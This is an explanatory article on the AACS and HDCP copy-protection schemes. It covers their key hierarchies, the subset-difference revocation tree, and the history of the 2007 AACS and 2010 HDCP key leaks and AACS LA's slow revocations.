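# Leaked Keys and Revocation in AACS and HDCP

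## What do AACS and HDCP protect, and what secrets do they put in each device?

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) and High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) are encryption schemes for commercial films. AACS encrypts a film on a high-definition disc, and HDCP encrypts it again as it passes along the cable from the player to the screen. Film studios wanted both so that customers could watch a film at full quality without being able to copy it. Both schemes depend on secret keys that manufacturers build into every player and television, and both include a way to cancel a leaked key.

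In 2007 an AACS key spread across the web, and in 2010 someone posted the table of secret numbers used to derive all of HDCP's first-generation keys. The body that runs AACS could repair part of the damage by changing the data on new discs, but the body that runs HDCP had no comparable remedy.

Both schemes remain in use. AACS dates from 2005, when the disc formats HD DVD and Blu-ray were competing to succeed the DVD. HD DVD lost, and AACS LA's web page *AACS Specifications* no longer offers the HD DVD volumes, "due to inactivity", though it still offers those for Blu-ray. Intel released HDCP 1.0 earlier, in February 2000. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2026), which lists HDCP versions for video in web browsers, still has entries for 1.x versions.

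### From the studio to the player

To release a film on disc, a studio sends it to a licensed replicator, a factory that presses discs. According to AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Pre-recorded Video Book* (2012), the replicator chooses one or more title keys and encrypts the film with them. A title key is symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts the film, so anyone who learns it can decrypt the film. The cipher is AES, a published US government standard, used here with 128-bit keys.

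The player needs the title key and can get it only from the disc, so the replicator puts the key there in encrypted form. To decrypt it, the player needs another secret, the media key, which it gets from a file called the media key block. AACS LA, the consortium that licenses AACS, prepares this file for the replicator.

Here the secrets inside the player come in. Every licensed player holds a set of device keys, 128-bit numbers that AACS LA issued to its manufacturer. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) gives the steps:

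1. The player searches the media key block for the entry that applies to it.
2. From one of its device keys it computes the processing key for that entry.
3. With the processing key it decrypts the entry and obtains the media key.
4. It combines the media key with the volume identifier, a number that the factory presses into the disc in a way that recordable discs cannot reproduce, and so decrypts the title key.
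5. With the title key it decrypts the film.

AACS delivers the media key through a media key block to allow revocation, which means making a leaked key useless for future content. If somebody extracts the device keys of one player and publishes them, AACS LA can issue a new media key block. Because the keys are arranged in a tree-like structure, every other player can still obtain the media key from the new block, but a player with the published keys cannot. Replicators put the new block on new discs. Discs already in people's homes keep the old block, so the leaked keys will always open them.

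A player also has to check that the files on a disc are genuine, and AACS uses a key pair for this. The owner of the pair keeps the private key and gives everyone the public key, from which nobody can in practice work out the private one. AACS LA uses its private key to compute a digital signature, a number that depends on both the key and the file. A player can use the public key to check that signature but not to produce one. Makers must store AACS LA's root public key in every device. Anyone can read this key without harm, but AACS LA asks makers to guard it against alteration. A person who takes a player apart can learn its device keys but cannot learn how to sign as AACS LA, because the private signing key was never in the player.

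### From the player to the screen

Once a player has decrypted a film, AACS encryption no longer protects the video, but the licence that manufacturers sign still restricts where the player may send it. AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022) allows players to send decrypted digital video only to outputs on an approved list. AACS rules govern the video until the output's own encryption takes over, and then the rules of the output scheme apply. On an HDMI cable, that scheme is HDCP. The agreement also phased out analogue video outputs. With some exceptions, players made after 2010 could send only a standard-definition picture through them, and after 2013 manufacturers could no longer make or sell players that sent AACS-protected films to an analogue video output.

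There is thus a short stretch, inside the player, where neither cipher covers the film. Only the manufacturer's engineering protects it there.

According to Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2003), a draft of version 1.1, the player must verify that the screen is a licensed device, encrypt the video so that nobody can record it off the cable, and shut out devices whose keys have leaked. For these purposes, each HDCP device contains forty secret 56-bit numbers, called device private keys, and one public 40-bit number, called the key selection vector, which identifies the device and always has twenty ones and twenty zeros.

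When the owner connects a player to a television, the player sends its identifier and a fresh pseudo-random number. The television sends back its own identifier, and the player checks that this contains twenty binary ones and is not on a list of revoked devices. Each device then combines its own private keys with the other's identifier. If both sets of keys are valid, both devices get the same 56-bit number. Somebody tapping the cable can see the identifiers but cannot repeat the calculation without the private keys. The television returns a short check value to show that it got the right number, and the player then sends encrypted video. If the exchange fails, the screen will probably stay black, according to a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) review of the scheme. An amplifier or splitter between the player and the screen goes through the same exchange and also reports the identifiers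 of the devices connected behind it, up to 128 devices in all.

The identifier and the forty private numbers work as a key pair. Anyone can generate a key pair in ordinary public-key cryptography, but only the central authority can generate one for HDCP, because calculating the private keys that match an identifier requires a master key that the authority keeps to itself, as Edward Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*. Working private keys are the only proof that a device has a licence. If a maker invents forty numbers, its device will calculate a different result from the device at the other end, and no picture will appear.

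To revoke HDCP devices, the licensing body sends film companies a list of the identifiers of compromised screens and repeaters, which the companies distribute with new films. According to Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024), neither the licence nor the specification requires a product to respond to a revoked identifier in any particular way, though the licences for other technologies in the same product may require a specific response.

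### The owner as the attacker

In AACS and HDCP, the studios treat the recipient as a potential attacker, whereas in textbook cryptography the sender and recipient trust each other and the attacker is an eavesdropper between them. A disc player has to work at home without outside authorization, so it must contain everything it needs to decrypt a film. Its owner can open the case and probe the chips unobserved, for as long as they like. If the player is a program on a computer, the owner can inspect its memory while it runs.

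In *DVD Encryption Broken*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (1999) argued that a computer displaying a film must at some moment hold both the key and the decrypted film, and that a skilled programmer can always find them. He accepted that the idea would work if decryption and display both happened inside tamperproof hardware, but considered such hardware "largely a myth". Chip designers have still tried to build it. In *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection*, a page on HDCP circuit designs, Intel promises that private keys and session keys never become accessible from outside the encrypted block.

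Schneier was writing about the Content Scramble System (CSS), which protected DVDs and had just been broken. Each DVD carried some 400 copies of its decryption key, each encrypted with a different player key. A Norwegian group called Masters of Reverse Engineering examined a software player from the company Xing and, Widescreen Review reported, found a player key that Xing had left unencrypted. That one key was enough to decrypt DVDs. CSS keys were also short, at 40 bits. A computer trying a million keys a second could test all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possibilities in under two weeks. Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, found weaknesses that let an attacker decrypt the content without a full search or any player's key, even if the hardware hid those keys well.

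The licensors could in principle have left the Xing key off future discs, but all players of a model shared a key, so this would have stopped every honest customer with that player from watching new films. CSS gave individual devices no revocable certificate. Once Stevenson had broken the cipher itself, withdrawing keys would have achieved little.

The designers of AACS changed most of this. Their stated criteria include a published cipher and the ability to revoke individual devices' keys. They also lengthened keys from 40 bits to 128, and each extra bit doubles the work of guessing a key. AACS LA says a set of device keys is typically unique to one device or application. If a manufacturer puts the same set in many copies of a product, AACS LA requires the product to accept updates and the manufacturer to renew the keys in advance, so that a revocation need not cut off paying customers.

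HDCP is less clearly a response to the failure of CSS, because Intel showed a first draft on 1 September 1999, some weeks before the CSS break became public. HDCP's designers wrote their own cipher and used 56-bit keys, but they too provided for revocation.

Schneier is right that somebody will get keys out of some devices, but his argument doesn't address how much each extraction harms the people who run the scheme. That depends on how many devices share the extracted key, what else an attacker can compute from it, and whether the authority can stop using it.

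### Who issues the keys, and what binds the people who hold the devices

AACS LA issues device keys and media key blocks and decides on revocations, which its licence calls "expiration". Its founders are Disney, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Panasonic, Sony, Toshiba and Warner Bros., a group that includes both film studios and makers of players and chips. The corresponding body for HDCP is Digital Content Protection LLC, whose *About DCP* describes it as a wholly owned subsidiary of Intel. It may appoint a separate company to generate the keys. Manufacturers pay it an annual fee plus a fee for each order of key sets, and receive no keys until they have paid. Both bodies require manufacturers to treat device keys as highly confidential and to build products that resist tampering.

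These contracts bind manufacturers but not the customers who buy players, so for customers the industry relies on anti-circumvention law. Such law makes it illegal to break a technical lock on a copyrighted work, or to supply tools for breaking it, even if no illegal copying follows. The United States adopted such a law in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and other countries have passed similar ones. Schneier doubted that it could do more than slow things down, because one person working anonymously in any country without such a law can write the software that everyone else then uses.

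### A processing key and a master key

News reports spoke of a leaked "key" in both 2007 and 2010, but the two secrets stood at opposite ends of their systems.

The AACS number of 2007 was a processing key, the intermediate value in step 2 above. It opened one entry in the media key blocks of the time. Many players could compute it, so it was not specific to any one of them. A pirate's program could use it with a disc's volume identifier to reach the title key without containing any device keys. A processing key comes from a device key by a one-way calculation, so nobody could work back from the published number to the device key behind it, or to the larger tree of keys that AACS LA keeps. AACS LA could also prepare new media key blocks with no entry that the number would open, which made the number useless for discs pressed with those blocks.

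The HDCP secret leaked in 2010 was a true master key, a 40-by-40 matrix that the licensing body had used to make the private keys of every HDCP 1.x device. Anyone who has the matrix can calculate the forty private keys for any valid identifier. This defeats both of HDCP's protections. An eavesdropper can read two identifiers off the cable, calculate the private keys and decrypt the video, and an unlicensed manufacturer can make devices that pass the check just as licensed ones do. Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, concluded that HDCP had become "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned".

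Revocation does not solve this. The licensing body can add an identifier to its list, but the owner of an unlicensed device can switch to another of the roughly 138 billion arrangements of twenty ones and twenty zeros. The licensing body cannot replace the matrix either, because the televisions and players already sold hold private keys made from the old one and would not work with new devices. Keeping the matrix in a vault did not protect it, because every HDCP device carries forty simple sums of its entries.

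## How can a disc lock out one player among two billion?

Nobody can change a disc after the factory presses it, and the player that reads it may be used for fifteen years without ever going online. AACS LA therefore cannot count on sending a player new keys or warning it that another player's keys have leaked. The disc itself has to carry any revocation information, and each player has to process that information with the keys it got at the factory. The disc must also work in players built after it was pressed.

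Locking out one player is a case of broadcast encryption, a term coined by Amos Fiat and Moni Naor, in which a sender encrypts one message so that only a chosen set of receivers can read it. Many broadcast encryption schemes assume that receivers get every transmission. After each revocation, the sender transmits new keys, and every remaining receiver replaces its old ones. A disc player whose owner buys two films a year would miss most of these changes unless each disc carried the whole history of revocations.

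AACS uses a scheme that Naor, Naor and Lotspiech designed for receivers that never update anything. Two of the three worked for IBM, which later helped to found AACS LA. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2002), first presented at the Crypto conference in 2001, describes the scheme.

### Three simple schemes that fail

If AACS LA gave every player the same key, a disc would need only one encrypted copy of the media key, but AACS LA could not exclude one player without excluding them all. As Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu (2009) point out, the need to exclude some receivers rules out a common key.

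AACS LA could instead give every player its own key and encrypt the media key separately for each one. To revoke a player, it would leave out that player's copy. AACS identifies players by 31-bit numbers, which allows for 2³¹, or 2,147,483,648, players. At 16 bytes per encrypted copy, the full list would take up 34 gigabytes, more than the 25 gigabytes a single-layer Blu-ray disc holds.

At the other extreme, AACS LA could create a key for every possible group of players. One encrypted copy would then always be enough, because the remaining players would share a key that no revoked player has. But each player would have to store the key of every group it belongs to. With eight players, each would store 128 keys, and each additional player would double that number. With three hundred players, each would need more keys than there are atoms in the observable universe.

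A workable scheme needs a more limited collection of groups. A few groups together must be able to cover any set of unrevoked players, and the collection must be regular enough that each player can store little. Naor and colleagues built their collection from a binary tree.

### Splitting the players into groups

Take a system of eight players and place them at the bottom of a tree, as its leaves. Each point above them, called a node, stands for all the players underneath it:

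```
                  1–8
          1–4             5–8
       1–2   3–4       5–6   7–8
      1  2   3  4     5  6   7  8
```

The simplest way to use the tree is to give every node its own random key and to give each player the keys on the path from its leaf to the top. Player 3 would hold four keys, for 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. If the keys of players 3 and 6 leak, the sender can no longer use any key that either of them holds, which rules out the top node, both halves, and the pairs 3–4 and 5–6. The keys for 1–2, 4, 5 and 7–8 still cover the other six players, so the disc needs four encrypted copies of the media key.

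The subset-difference method needs two groups. Each group contains every player under one node except those under some lower node. The groups "1–4 except 3" and "5–8 except 6" cover all six remaining players and neither revoked one.

A short procedure finds the groups for any set of revoked players:

1. Pick two revoked leaves whose paths upwards meet at a node with no other revoked leaf below it.
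2. On each side of that meeting point, form a group of everybody except the revoked leaf. If the revoked leaf is the only player on its side, no group is necessary.
3. Treat the whole meeting point as a single revoked leaf, and repeat until only one is left.
4. If that last one is not the top of the tree, form a final group of everybody outside it.

The paths of players 3 and 6 meet at the top of the tree, so the procedure stops after one round. The paths of players 1 and 3 meet lower, at 1–4, which gives the groups "1–2 except 1" and "3–4 except 3". Revoking these two players therefore also requires a third group, "1–8 except 1–4", to cover the other half of the tree.

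Each round of the procedure adds at most two groups and reduces the number of revoked leaves by one. With r revoked players, there are r − 1 rounds followed by at most one final group, so the disc needs at most 2r − 1 encryptions. This limit doesn't depend on the total number of players, so revoking one player takes one encryption whether the system has eight players or two billion.

### Why a player cannot compute the key that excludes it

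Every group needs a key that only its members can obtain. If the sender chose these keys independently, the storage problem would return. In the eight-player tree, each player belongs to 17 groups, counting the group of everybody. In large systems, each player belongs to about four times as many groups as there are players, so a full tree of 2³¹ leaves would require more than 100 gigabytes of secret storage in every player.

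Naor and colleagues avoided this by computing the keys from one another with a one-way function, which nobody can feasibly reverse. For all the groups of the form "1–4 except somebody", the sender picks one random number, called a label, for the node 1–4. The function turns this label into a label for the left branch, a label for the right branch and a key. The sender then applies the same function to the labels of 1–2 and 3–4, and so on down to the leaves. The key for "1–4 except 3" is the one the function produces from the label at leaf 3.

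Each player under 1–4 receives the labels of the nodes that branch off its own path, and no others:

- Player 1 receives the labels of 2 and 3–4. From the label of 3–4 it computes the label of 3, and from that the key.
- Player 2 receives the labels of 1 and 3–4, and makes the same calculation.
- Player 4 receives the labels of 3 and 1–2, so it already has the label it needs.
- Player 3 receives the labels of 4 and 1–2. It can compute the labels of 1, 2 and 4, but to reach the label of 3 it would have to start from 3–4 or 1–4, and it has neither.

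Players 5 to 8 receive none of these labels, so they cannot compute the key either. Each player can therefore compute the keys that exclude other players, but never a key that excludes itself.

The sender repeats this for every node that has players below it, with a fresh random label each time. Player 3 sits under three such nodes and therefore stores six labels:

| Starting node | Labels that player 3 stores | Labels that it cannot compute |
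|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 5–8, 1–2, 4 | 1–8, 1–4, 3–4, 3 |
| 1–4 | 1–2, 4 | 1–4, 3–4, 3 |
| 3–4 | 4 | 3–4, 3 |

Attackers might try to pool the keys of several revoked players. Suppose that the keys of players 3 and 4 have leaked, and that the disc uses the group "1–8 except 3–4". Player 3 holds the label of 4 and player 4 holds the label of 3, so together they have both labels below the node 3–4. But they need the label of 3–4 itself, and they can't compute it from the labels below because the function that derives labels is one-way. Naor and colleagues proved that even if all the revoked players combine everything they store, they learn nothing useful about the message, provided that the encryption is sound and nobody can tell the output of the one-way function from random numbers.

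### What the method costs

A tree with d levels below the top requires d + (d − 1) + ... + 1 labels in each player, which adds up to d(d + 1)/2. Naor and colleagues add one more key for the case in which nobody is revoked. Storage thus grows with the square of the tree's depth, but the depth grows very slowly: doubling the number of players adds a single level. For 2³¹ players and 1,000 revocations, the schemes compare as follows:

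| Scheme | Encryptions on the disc | Keys in each player |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for every player | about 2.1 billion | 1 |
| Whole subtrees | up to about 21,000 | 32 |
| Subset-difference | at most 1,999 | 497 |

The limit of 2r − 1 is the worst case. For revoked players scattered at random, Naor and colleagues proved an average of at most 1.38 encryptions per revocation and found about 1.25 in simulations. AACS LA gives the average as 1.28.

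There is not much room to shrink the revocation data. Anyone with a full set of players could test which of them can decrypt a disc, so the data on the disc must in some form contain the list of revoked players. Naor and colleagues calculate that when a few players among two billion are revoked, the list alone takes about four bytes per revoked player, while AACS uses about 27. They also compared their subset-difference method with the one in Content Protection for Recordable Media, an earlier scheme from IBM, Intel, Panasonic and Toshiba. All else equal, subset-difference could handle about 25 times as many revocations.

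### How AACS set the numbers

According to AACS LA, the tree in AACS is 31 levels deep, but each player has only 253 labels, which AACS calls device keys. A full 31-level tree would require 31·32/2 = 496 keys per player, while 253 = 22·23/2 is the number for a 22-level tree. AACS LA's specification explains the difference in general terms, saying that in most applications the keys for the largest subtrees do not exist.

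The cryptographer Hal Finney explained the arrangement in a post that Financial Cryptography reprinted as *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'* (2007). AACS applies the method only to the lowest 22 levels. The nine levels above just divide the players into 2⁹ = 512 independent subtrees, each with 4,194,304 leaves.

Naor and colleagues had suggested this kind of trade. If the sender gives up the groups that start near the top of the tree, each player stores fewer keys, and the disc needs at most one extra encryption for each subtree. In AACS, each player stores 243 fewer keys, which saves just under four kilobytes of secret memory, and each disc needs up to 512 more entries. An entry takes 21 bytes, five to identify the group and 16 for the encrypted media key, so all 512 take up less than 11 kilobytes. The trade is sensible because secret memory inside a chip is more expensive than space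 on a disc.

The paper's formula would give 254 keys for 22 levels, one more than AACS uses. The extra key is for when no player has been revoked, because every other group in the subset-difference method excludes at least one leaf. AACS LA avoided needing that key by always excluding a leaf. Finney wrote that one leaf in each subtree belongs to no player and counts as revoked from the start. On the first discs, the entry for each subtree covered every leaf except the empty one, and all the players in that subtree used the same processing key to open it.

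In Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), Edward Felten observed that every disc then on sale seemed to list the same 512 processing keys, and that each player could compute exactly one of them. Any one of the 512 was enough to obtain the media key. Finney thought that AACS LA had placed players in only one subtree, which would mean that every player on sale used the same processing key. The key that spread across the web that year was a processing key of this kind.

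When AACS LA revokes a real player, it has to drop the group "everybody except the empty leaf" in that player's subtree, since the group contains the player. It replaces that entry with at most three others, which exclude both the empty leaf and the revoked player. The entries for the other 511 subtrees can stay the same.

AACS LA can keep revoking players for a long time. Each revocation takes an average of 1.28 entries of 21 bytes, so one megabyte has room for about 39,000 revocations, and players must be able to process media key blocks larger than a megabyte.

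### From the device key to the film

A player first searches the media key block for the entry that applies to it. The player's 31-bit number gives its path through the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right. Each entry specifies an upper node and a lower node, and applies if the player's path passes through the upper node but not the lower one. The player can check this by comparing a few leading digits.

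If no entry applies, the player must conclude that it has been revoked. AACS LA lets the manufacturer decide what happens next, and suggests a diagnostic code for a service technician as one possibility.

Otherwise the player takes the stored device key that lies at or above the entry's lower node and works down to that node with the one-way function, which AACS builds from the AES cipher. This takes at most 22 applications, which is trivial even for a cheap chip. At the lower node, the function gives the processing key, which decrypts the entry's 16 bytes. Players in different subtrees use different entries and processing keys but get the same media key. The block also contains a test value that decrypts to a known pattern under the correct media key, so a player can check its result.

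Players that are not PC-based, and whose makers do not regularly renew their keys, need an extra step to get the media key. Their device keys yield only a precursor, which they must combine with another number from the disc, called key conversion data. AACS LA added this step so that nobody could take device keys from such a player and use them directly in a different type of player. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in slides for a talk at a Chaos Computer Club event that PC drives do not read the key conversion data and may be physically unable to. If so, device keys from a living-room player would be of little use to someone writing software for a PC.

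Once a player has the media key, the remaining steps are the same for every player. Another one-way function combines the media key with the volume identifier to produce the volume unique key, which decrypts the title key.

A leak does more damage the nearer it is to the start of this chain:

| Leaked secret | What an attacker can decrypt with it |
|---|---|
| Title key | The film on one release |
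| Volume unique key | The title keys of one release |
| Media key | Releases made with the same media key, given their volume identifiers |
| Processing key | Releases whose media key block has an entry for that key, given their volume identifiers |
| A player's full set of device keys | Releases made before AACS LA revoked the player, given their volume identifiers |

Revocation applies to the keys in the last two rows. If only a title key leaks, AACS LA has nothing to revoke, because no future release uses that key and the key does not identify the player it came from.

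### The discs already sold

Revocation protects only future releases because old discs keep their old media key blocks. The security firm Independent Security Evaluators made this one of its main criticisms of AACS in *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), a year before the first AACS discs went on sale. The firm was assessing Self-Protecting Digital Content, a different technology in which each disc carries its own security program, and recommended adding it to AACS, but its criticism of AACS does not depend on that comparison.

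The limit also applies to players that AACS LA has not yet issued keys for. Buyers expect a new player to play ten-year-old discs, so its keys must open the old media key blocks. Anyone who extracts those keys gains access to the whole back catalogue.

Xu (2020), in *On the Security of Group Communication Schemes*, describes the same weakness in stateless schemes generally. An attacker who has recorded all the encrypted messages and later breaks into a single receiver that was never revoked can recover every past key. With films, the attacker does not have to record anything, because the encrypted messages are on the discs sold in shops. Xu's remedy is for receivers to change their keys over time, so that a later break-in does not expose earlier messages. This makes sense for a military radio network but not for a film collection, because without the old keys the owner could no longer play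 the old discs.

Personal computers are a partial exception, because the disc drive and the player program check each other's credentials before the drive sends the volume identifier. AACS LA puts a signed list of revoked programs near the front of each ordinary media key block, and the drive keeps the newest list it has read. One new disc can therefore make a drive refuse a revoked program from then on, even when the owner puts in an old disc. The leaked device keys still work on that old disc for anyone who can get its volume identifier another way.

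### One leaf for a program, one for each machine

AACS LA can revoke only what has a separate place in the tree. In 2007, Finney reported a common belief that all copies of a software player counted as one device, with one leaf and one set of device keys, while each hardware player had its own leaf. A software company can't put different secrets in each downloaded copy as easily as a factory can put them in each chip, though the tree would allow it.

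When every copy of a program shares one set of device keys, a leak from one copy forces AACS LA to revoke every copy, so it requires such programs to accept updates. New discs commonly revoke programs that are behind on their updates. The updated version has new device keys, which are again the same in every copy. If its makers have not also fixed the weakness that exposed the old keys, the attacker can extract the new ones in the same way.

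For hardware, the tree lets AACS LA revoke a single player without affecting others of the same model. Independent Security Evaluators doubted that this would help for long. Revoking single players works only while extracting their keys is rare or expensive. Once someone has found a way into one player, extracting keys from another of the same model may cost much less, and an attacker whose player is revoked can buy another.

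AACS LA could then revoke the entire model. This might take almost no space on the disc, because if the model's players occupy all the leaves under one node, they count as a single revocation, however many there are. But it would cut off every honest owner of that model, just as withdrawing the Xing key from DVDs would have done.

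## How were the AACS keys found, and how long did each revocation hold?

The first AACS discs went on sale in April 2006, and the first discs that locked out a player followed about thirteen months later. In between, members of Doom9, a web forum about copying DVDs, worked back along the chain of keys, from the title keys of single films to the device keys of a licensed player. They found the keys in the memory of PCs running licensed player programs, without breaking the AES cipher or finding a fault in the tree of keys.

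### From single films to every film

On 26 December 2006 a Doom9 member with the alias muslix64 posted a program called BackupHDDVD. It contained no keys, so users had to find a disc's title key themselves. The program then decrypted the film with AES, as a licensed player would. Muslix64's original complaint was that player programs lowered the picture quality, or refused to play the disc, unless the graphics card and monitor both supported HDCP, which few did at the time.

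In mid-January 2007 other members found keys for several films while running WinDVD, a player program from Corel's subsidiary InterVideo. A decrypted copy of the film *Serenity* appeared on a file-sharing site around 13 January, and two days later a website opened with a database of title keys. AACS LA acknowledged the attacks on 24 January and urged software makers to limit the exposure of keys in memory. CyberLink, maker of the rival program PowerDVD, had already denied that anyone could have used PowerDVD to get the keys.

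Each title key opened only one release, so someone had to buy every new disc, extract its key and publish it before anyone else could use BackupHDDVD on that release. J. Alex Halderman, writing for Princeton CITP in February, called these attacks cumbersome and pointed out that key-sharing websites were vulnerable to legal threats.

On 11 February a member called arnezami posted a processing key that worked on every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale. The first device keys, those of WinDVD 8, followed on 24 February. *AACS Device Key Found* (henrypijames, 2007), a post on the news site Slashdot, reports that a member called ATARI Vampire found them by building on the work of muslix64 and arnezami. In early March another member posted the private key that PowerDVD used to prove its identity to disc drives. Other programs could use this key to get volume identifiers from a drive.

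In *More AACS Cracking*, written after arnezami's post, Schneier noted that the designers of both disc formats had expected such cracks and provided ways to restore security for future films. He thought the interesting question was how well the formats would recover.

### Why all the discs had the same processing keys

Arnezami's number opened every disc only because AACS LA had used the same processing keys on all of them, although it could have varied them. In the eight-player tree, if leaf 8 is empty, the simplest media key block has a single entry, for the group "1–8 except 8". On the next film AACS LA could use two entries, for "1–8 except 7–8" and "7–8 except 8". The same seven players could play both films, but the processing key from the first would not open the second. Doing this in all 512 subtrees would have added about 11 kilobytes to a disc.

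Edward Felten, writing for Princeton CITP on 19 February, argued that arnezami would have had to extract and publish many processing keys if discs had used different entries. He could not explain why AACS LA had made the task so easy. Varying the entries would probably have gained AACS LA only about two weeks, because WinDVD's device keys came out 13 days after the processing key. Until AACS LA revokes them, those device keys open a disc whichever entries it uses.

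Halderman expected AACS LA to vary the entries on later discs, so that a leaked processing key would open a few films at most. AACS LA does not seem to have done this on the next set of discs. When a new processing key appeared in May, Doom9 members reported that it opened the new version of the media key block, not just one film.

Felten's figure was that the leaked number could have come from about 0.2% of players, which is right if AACS LA had spread its players evenly across the 512 subtrees. Finney thought AACS LA had placed them all in one subtree. In that case, every player could compute the number, and the leak ruled out none of them.

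AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* of February 2006, the specification in force at the time, does not settle this, because it does not mention 512 subtrees or explain how AACS LA allots players to them. The number 512 is inferred from the 253 device keys in each player. The same arithmetic casts doubt on another of Felten's figures, that each player can calculate a few billion processing keys. That figure would be right for a full tree of 31 levels, but a player in a subtree of 22 levels can calculate about 17 million.

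AACS LA hardly needed the clue in this case. Finney observed in the post that Financial Cryptography reprinted that the attackers had barely tried to hide which programs they were using.

### The hundred days before the first new discs

AACS LA first announced its response on 6 April 2007. It explained in its notice that it would "expire" the keys of the affected programs and that their makers would supply new keys through free online updates. A copy of the notice on the Greek forum avclub.gr, dated 16 April, lists updates for WinDVD and PowerDVD. Corel had released its WinDVD update on 6 April, and according to the news report *HD DVD Blu-ray protection in question after attacks*, HD DVDs issued after 23 April would not play in the old version. However, the first discs with a new media key block were due in shops on 22 May, 100 days after arnezami's post and 87 days after the WinDVD device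 keys appeared.

Much of the delay came from the licence. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* reports that player manufacturers were entitled to 90 days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys. For 23 April, that notice would have had to begin by 23 January, the day before AACS LA acknowledged the first attacks. If manufacturers got their full notice, AACS LA must have started the process because of the title keys, before anyone had published a processing key.

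Manufacturers needed the time to rewrite their software. AACS LA can issue new device keys quickly, but the programmers had to restructure WinDVD so that attackers could not find the new keys in the same way. That took months, and studios reportedly postponed some releases to wait for the new software, according to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007). Factories then had to master new discs and ship them to shops, which Princeton CITP estimated would take at least several weeks, even if AACS LA negotiated a shorter notice period.

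The delay also gave customers time to install the update. The Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (2007) called the revocation of software "a blunt instrument", because it affected everyone who used WinDVD or PowerDVD, including people who had played only films they had bought or rented. Corel warned its customers that they would be unable to play high-definition discs without the free update. According to AACS LA's notice, manufacturers could ensure that customers updated before the new discs reached them.

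Owners of stand-alone players did not have to do anything. Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007) reports that Michael Ayers, the chairman of AACS LA, said the organisation could respond to future attacks in the same way, by replacing the compromised keys. In a statement that CDRinfo published, he also confirmed that each hardware player has its own set of keys, which Finney describes only as a common belief.

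The same CDRinfo report said that hackers had already bypassed the WinDVD update using Microsoft's Xbox 360 HD DVD drive. Several readers of Felten's blog pointed out that this was misleading. The hackers had altered the drive's internal software so that it gave out volume identifiers without checking a program's credentials, but they still needed a current processing key or device keys to decrypt a new disc.

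One of those readers explained the episode by distinguishing explicit from implicit revocation. Explicit revocation depends on a drive obeying a list, and owners can alter their drives to ignore it. Implicit revocation works through the media key block, and altering the player does not help because the information the player needs is not on the disc.

### SlySoft's second key

SlySoft, a company based in Antigua, sold AnyDVD, a Windows program that removed copy protection from discs. On 17 May 2007, five days before the new discs were due in shops, it released an update that could copy them. Customers who had obtained the discs early had just confirmed that AACS LA's revocation had stopped the old leaked keys from working on them. Princeton CITP wrote on 18 May that SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from another player some time before and kept quiet about it.

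SlySoft had good reason to wait. Until May, the published keys opened every disc, so a second key would have been no use to its customers. If SlySoft had put the key into its program early, AACS LA could have worked out which player it came from and revoked both players on the same discs. Because SlySoft held the key back, AACS LA had to give another 90 days' notice, and AnyDVD could copy new releases in the meantime. An attacker with several unpublished keys can repeat this, using each key only after AACS LA has revoked the last.

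The evidence for this account is indirect, because SlySoft never published its methods. The company said that AnyDVD did not depend on compromised keys and that revocation would not affect it. But SlySoft had to update the program to handle new media key blocks, as one would expect if it contained keys. Doom9 members also believed that AnyDVD used PowerDVD's credentials to communicate with disc drives. In slides for its talk at the Chaos Computer Club event at the end of 2007, the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that SlySoft's updates included new device or processing keys, and judged that the company was breaking media key blocks faster than AACS LA could replace them.

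People without SlySoft's software could soon decrypt the new discs too. On 23 May, the day after the official release, an anonymous reader posted the new processing key in a comment on Felten's blog, and about a week later arnezami confirmed that it worked. In the preceding weeks, AACS LA's lawyers had demanded that websites remove the old key, which was already useless on the new discs.

In April, Princeton CITP had guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract keys from the updated programs. SlySoft's update came 41 days after Corel's, and the new key was published 47 days after Corel's. Neither interval is a fair test of the guess, because SlySoft's key probably came from a different player and nobody had much reason to reveal a new key before discs needed it.

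### How long the later media key blocks held

Whenever AACS LA changes the set of revoked players, it gives the media key block a higher version number. The leaks and revocations can therefore be traced version by version, mainly through posts on the Doom9 and SlySoft forums. Versions 2, 5 and 6 never appeared on discs.

| Break | Next media key block in use | Days from break to new block | First known break of the new block | Days the new block held |
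|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2007 | 22 May 2007 (version 3) | 100 | 17 May 2007 | 0 (broken 5 days before release) |
| 17 May 2007 | 7 September 2007 (version 4) | 113 | 30 October 2007 | 53 |
| 30 October 2007 | 6 April 2008 (version 7) | 159 | 11 April 2008 | 5 |
| 11 April 2008 | 26 August 2008 (version 8) | 137 | 26 August 2008 | 0 |
| 26 August 2008 | about 3 September 2008 (version 9) | about 8 | 20 March 2009 | about 198 |

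In the 470 days between 22 May 2007 and 3 September 2008, there were at most 58 on which attackers had no known way to copy the newest discs. Even this count favors AACS LA, because the 53 days in the second row start when AACS LA revoked the May key, but the first films with version 4, *Transformers* and *Spider-Man 3*, did not reach shops until October.

AACS LA took between 100 and 159 days to respond to each of the first four breaks, longer than the 90-day notice period. Shortening that period would have helped, but not enough to change the result, because even if AACS LA had replaced the key within a month each time, SlySoft would have caught up with version 7 in a few days and with version 8 immediately.

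The last row may show a recovery, but its figures don't measure the same thing as the earlier ones. Version 9 held for more than six months, and version 12, which dates from October 2008, held until 6 April 2009. The 2008 dates are when SlySoft's own customers could copy the discs. The 2009 dates are when Doom9 members reported success, including the day in March when the processing keys for versions 9 and 10 became public together. SlySoft may have broken these versions months earlier without telling anyone how.

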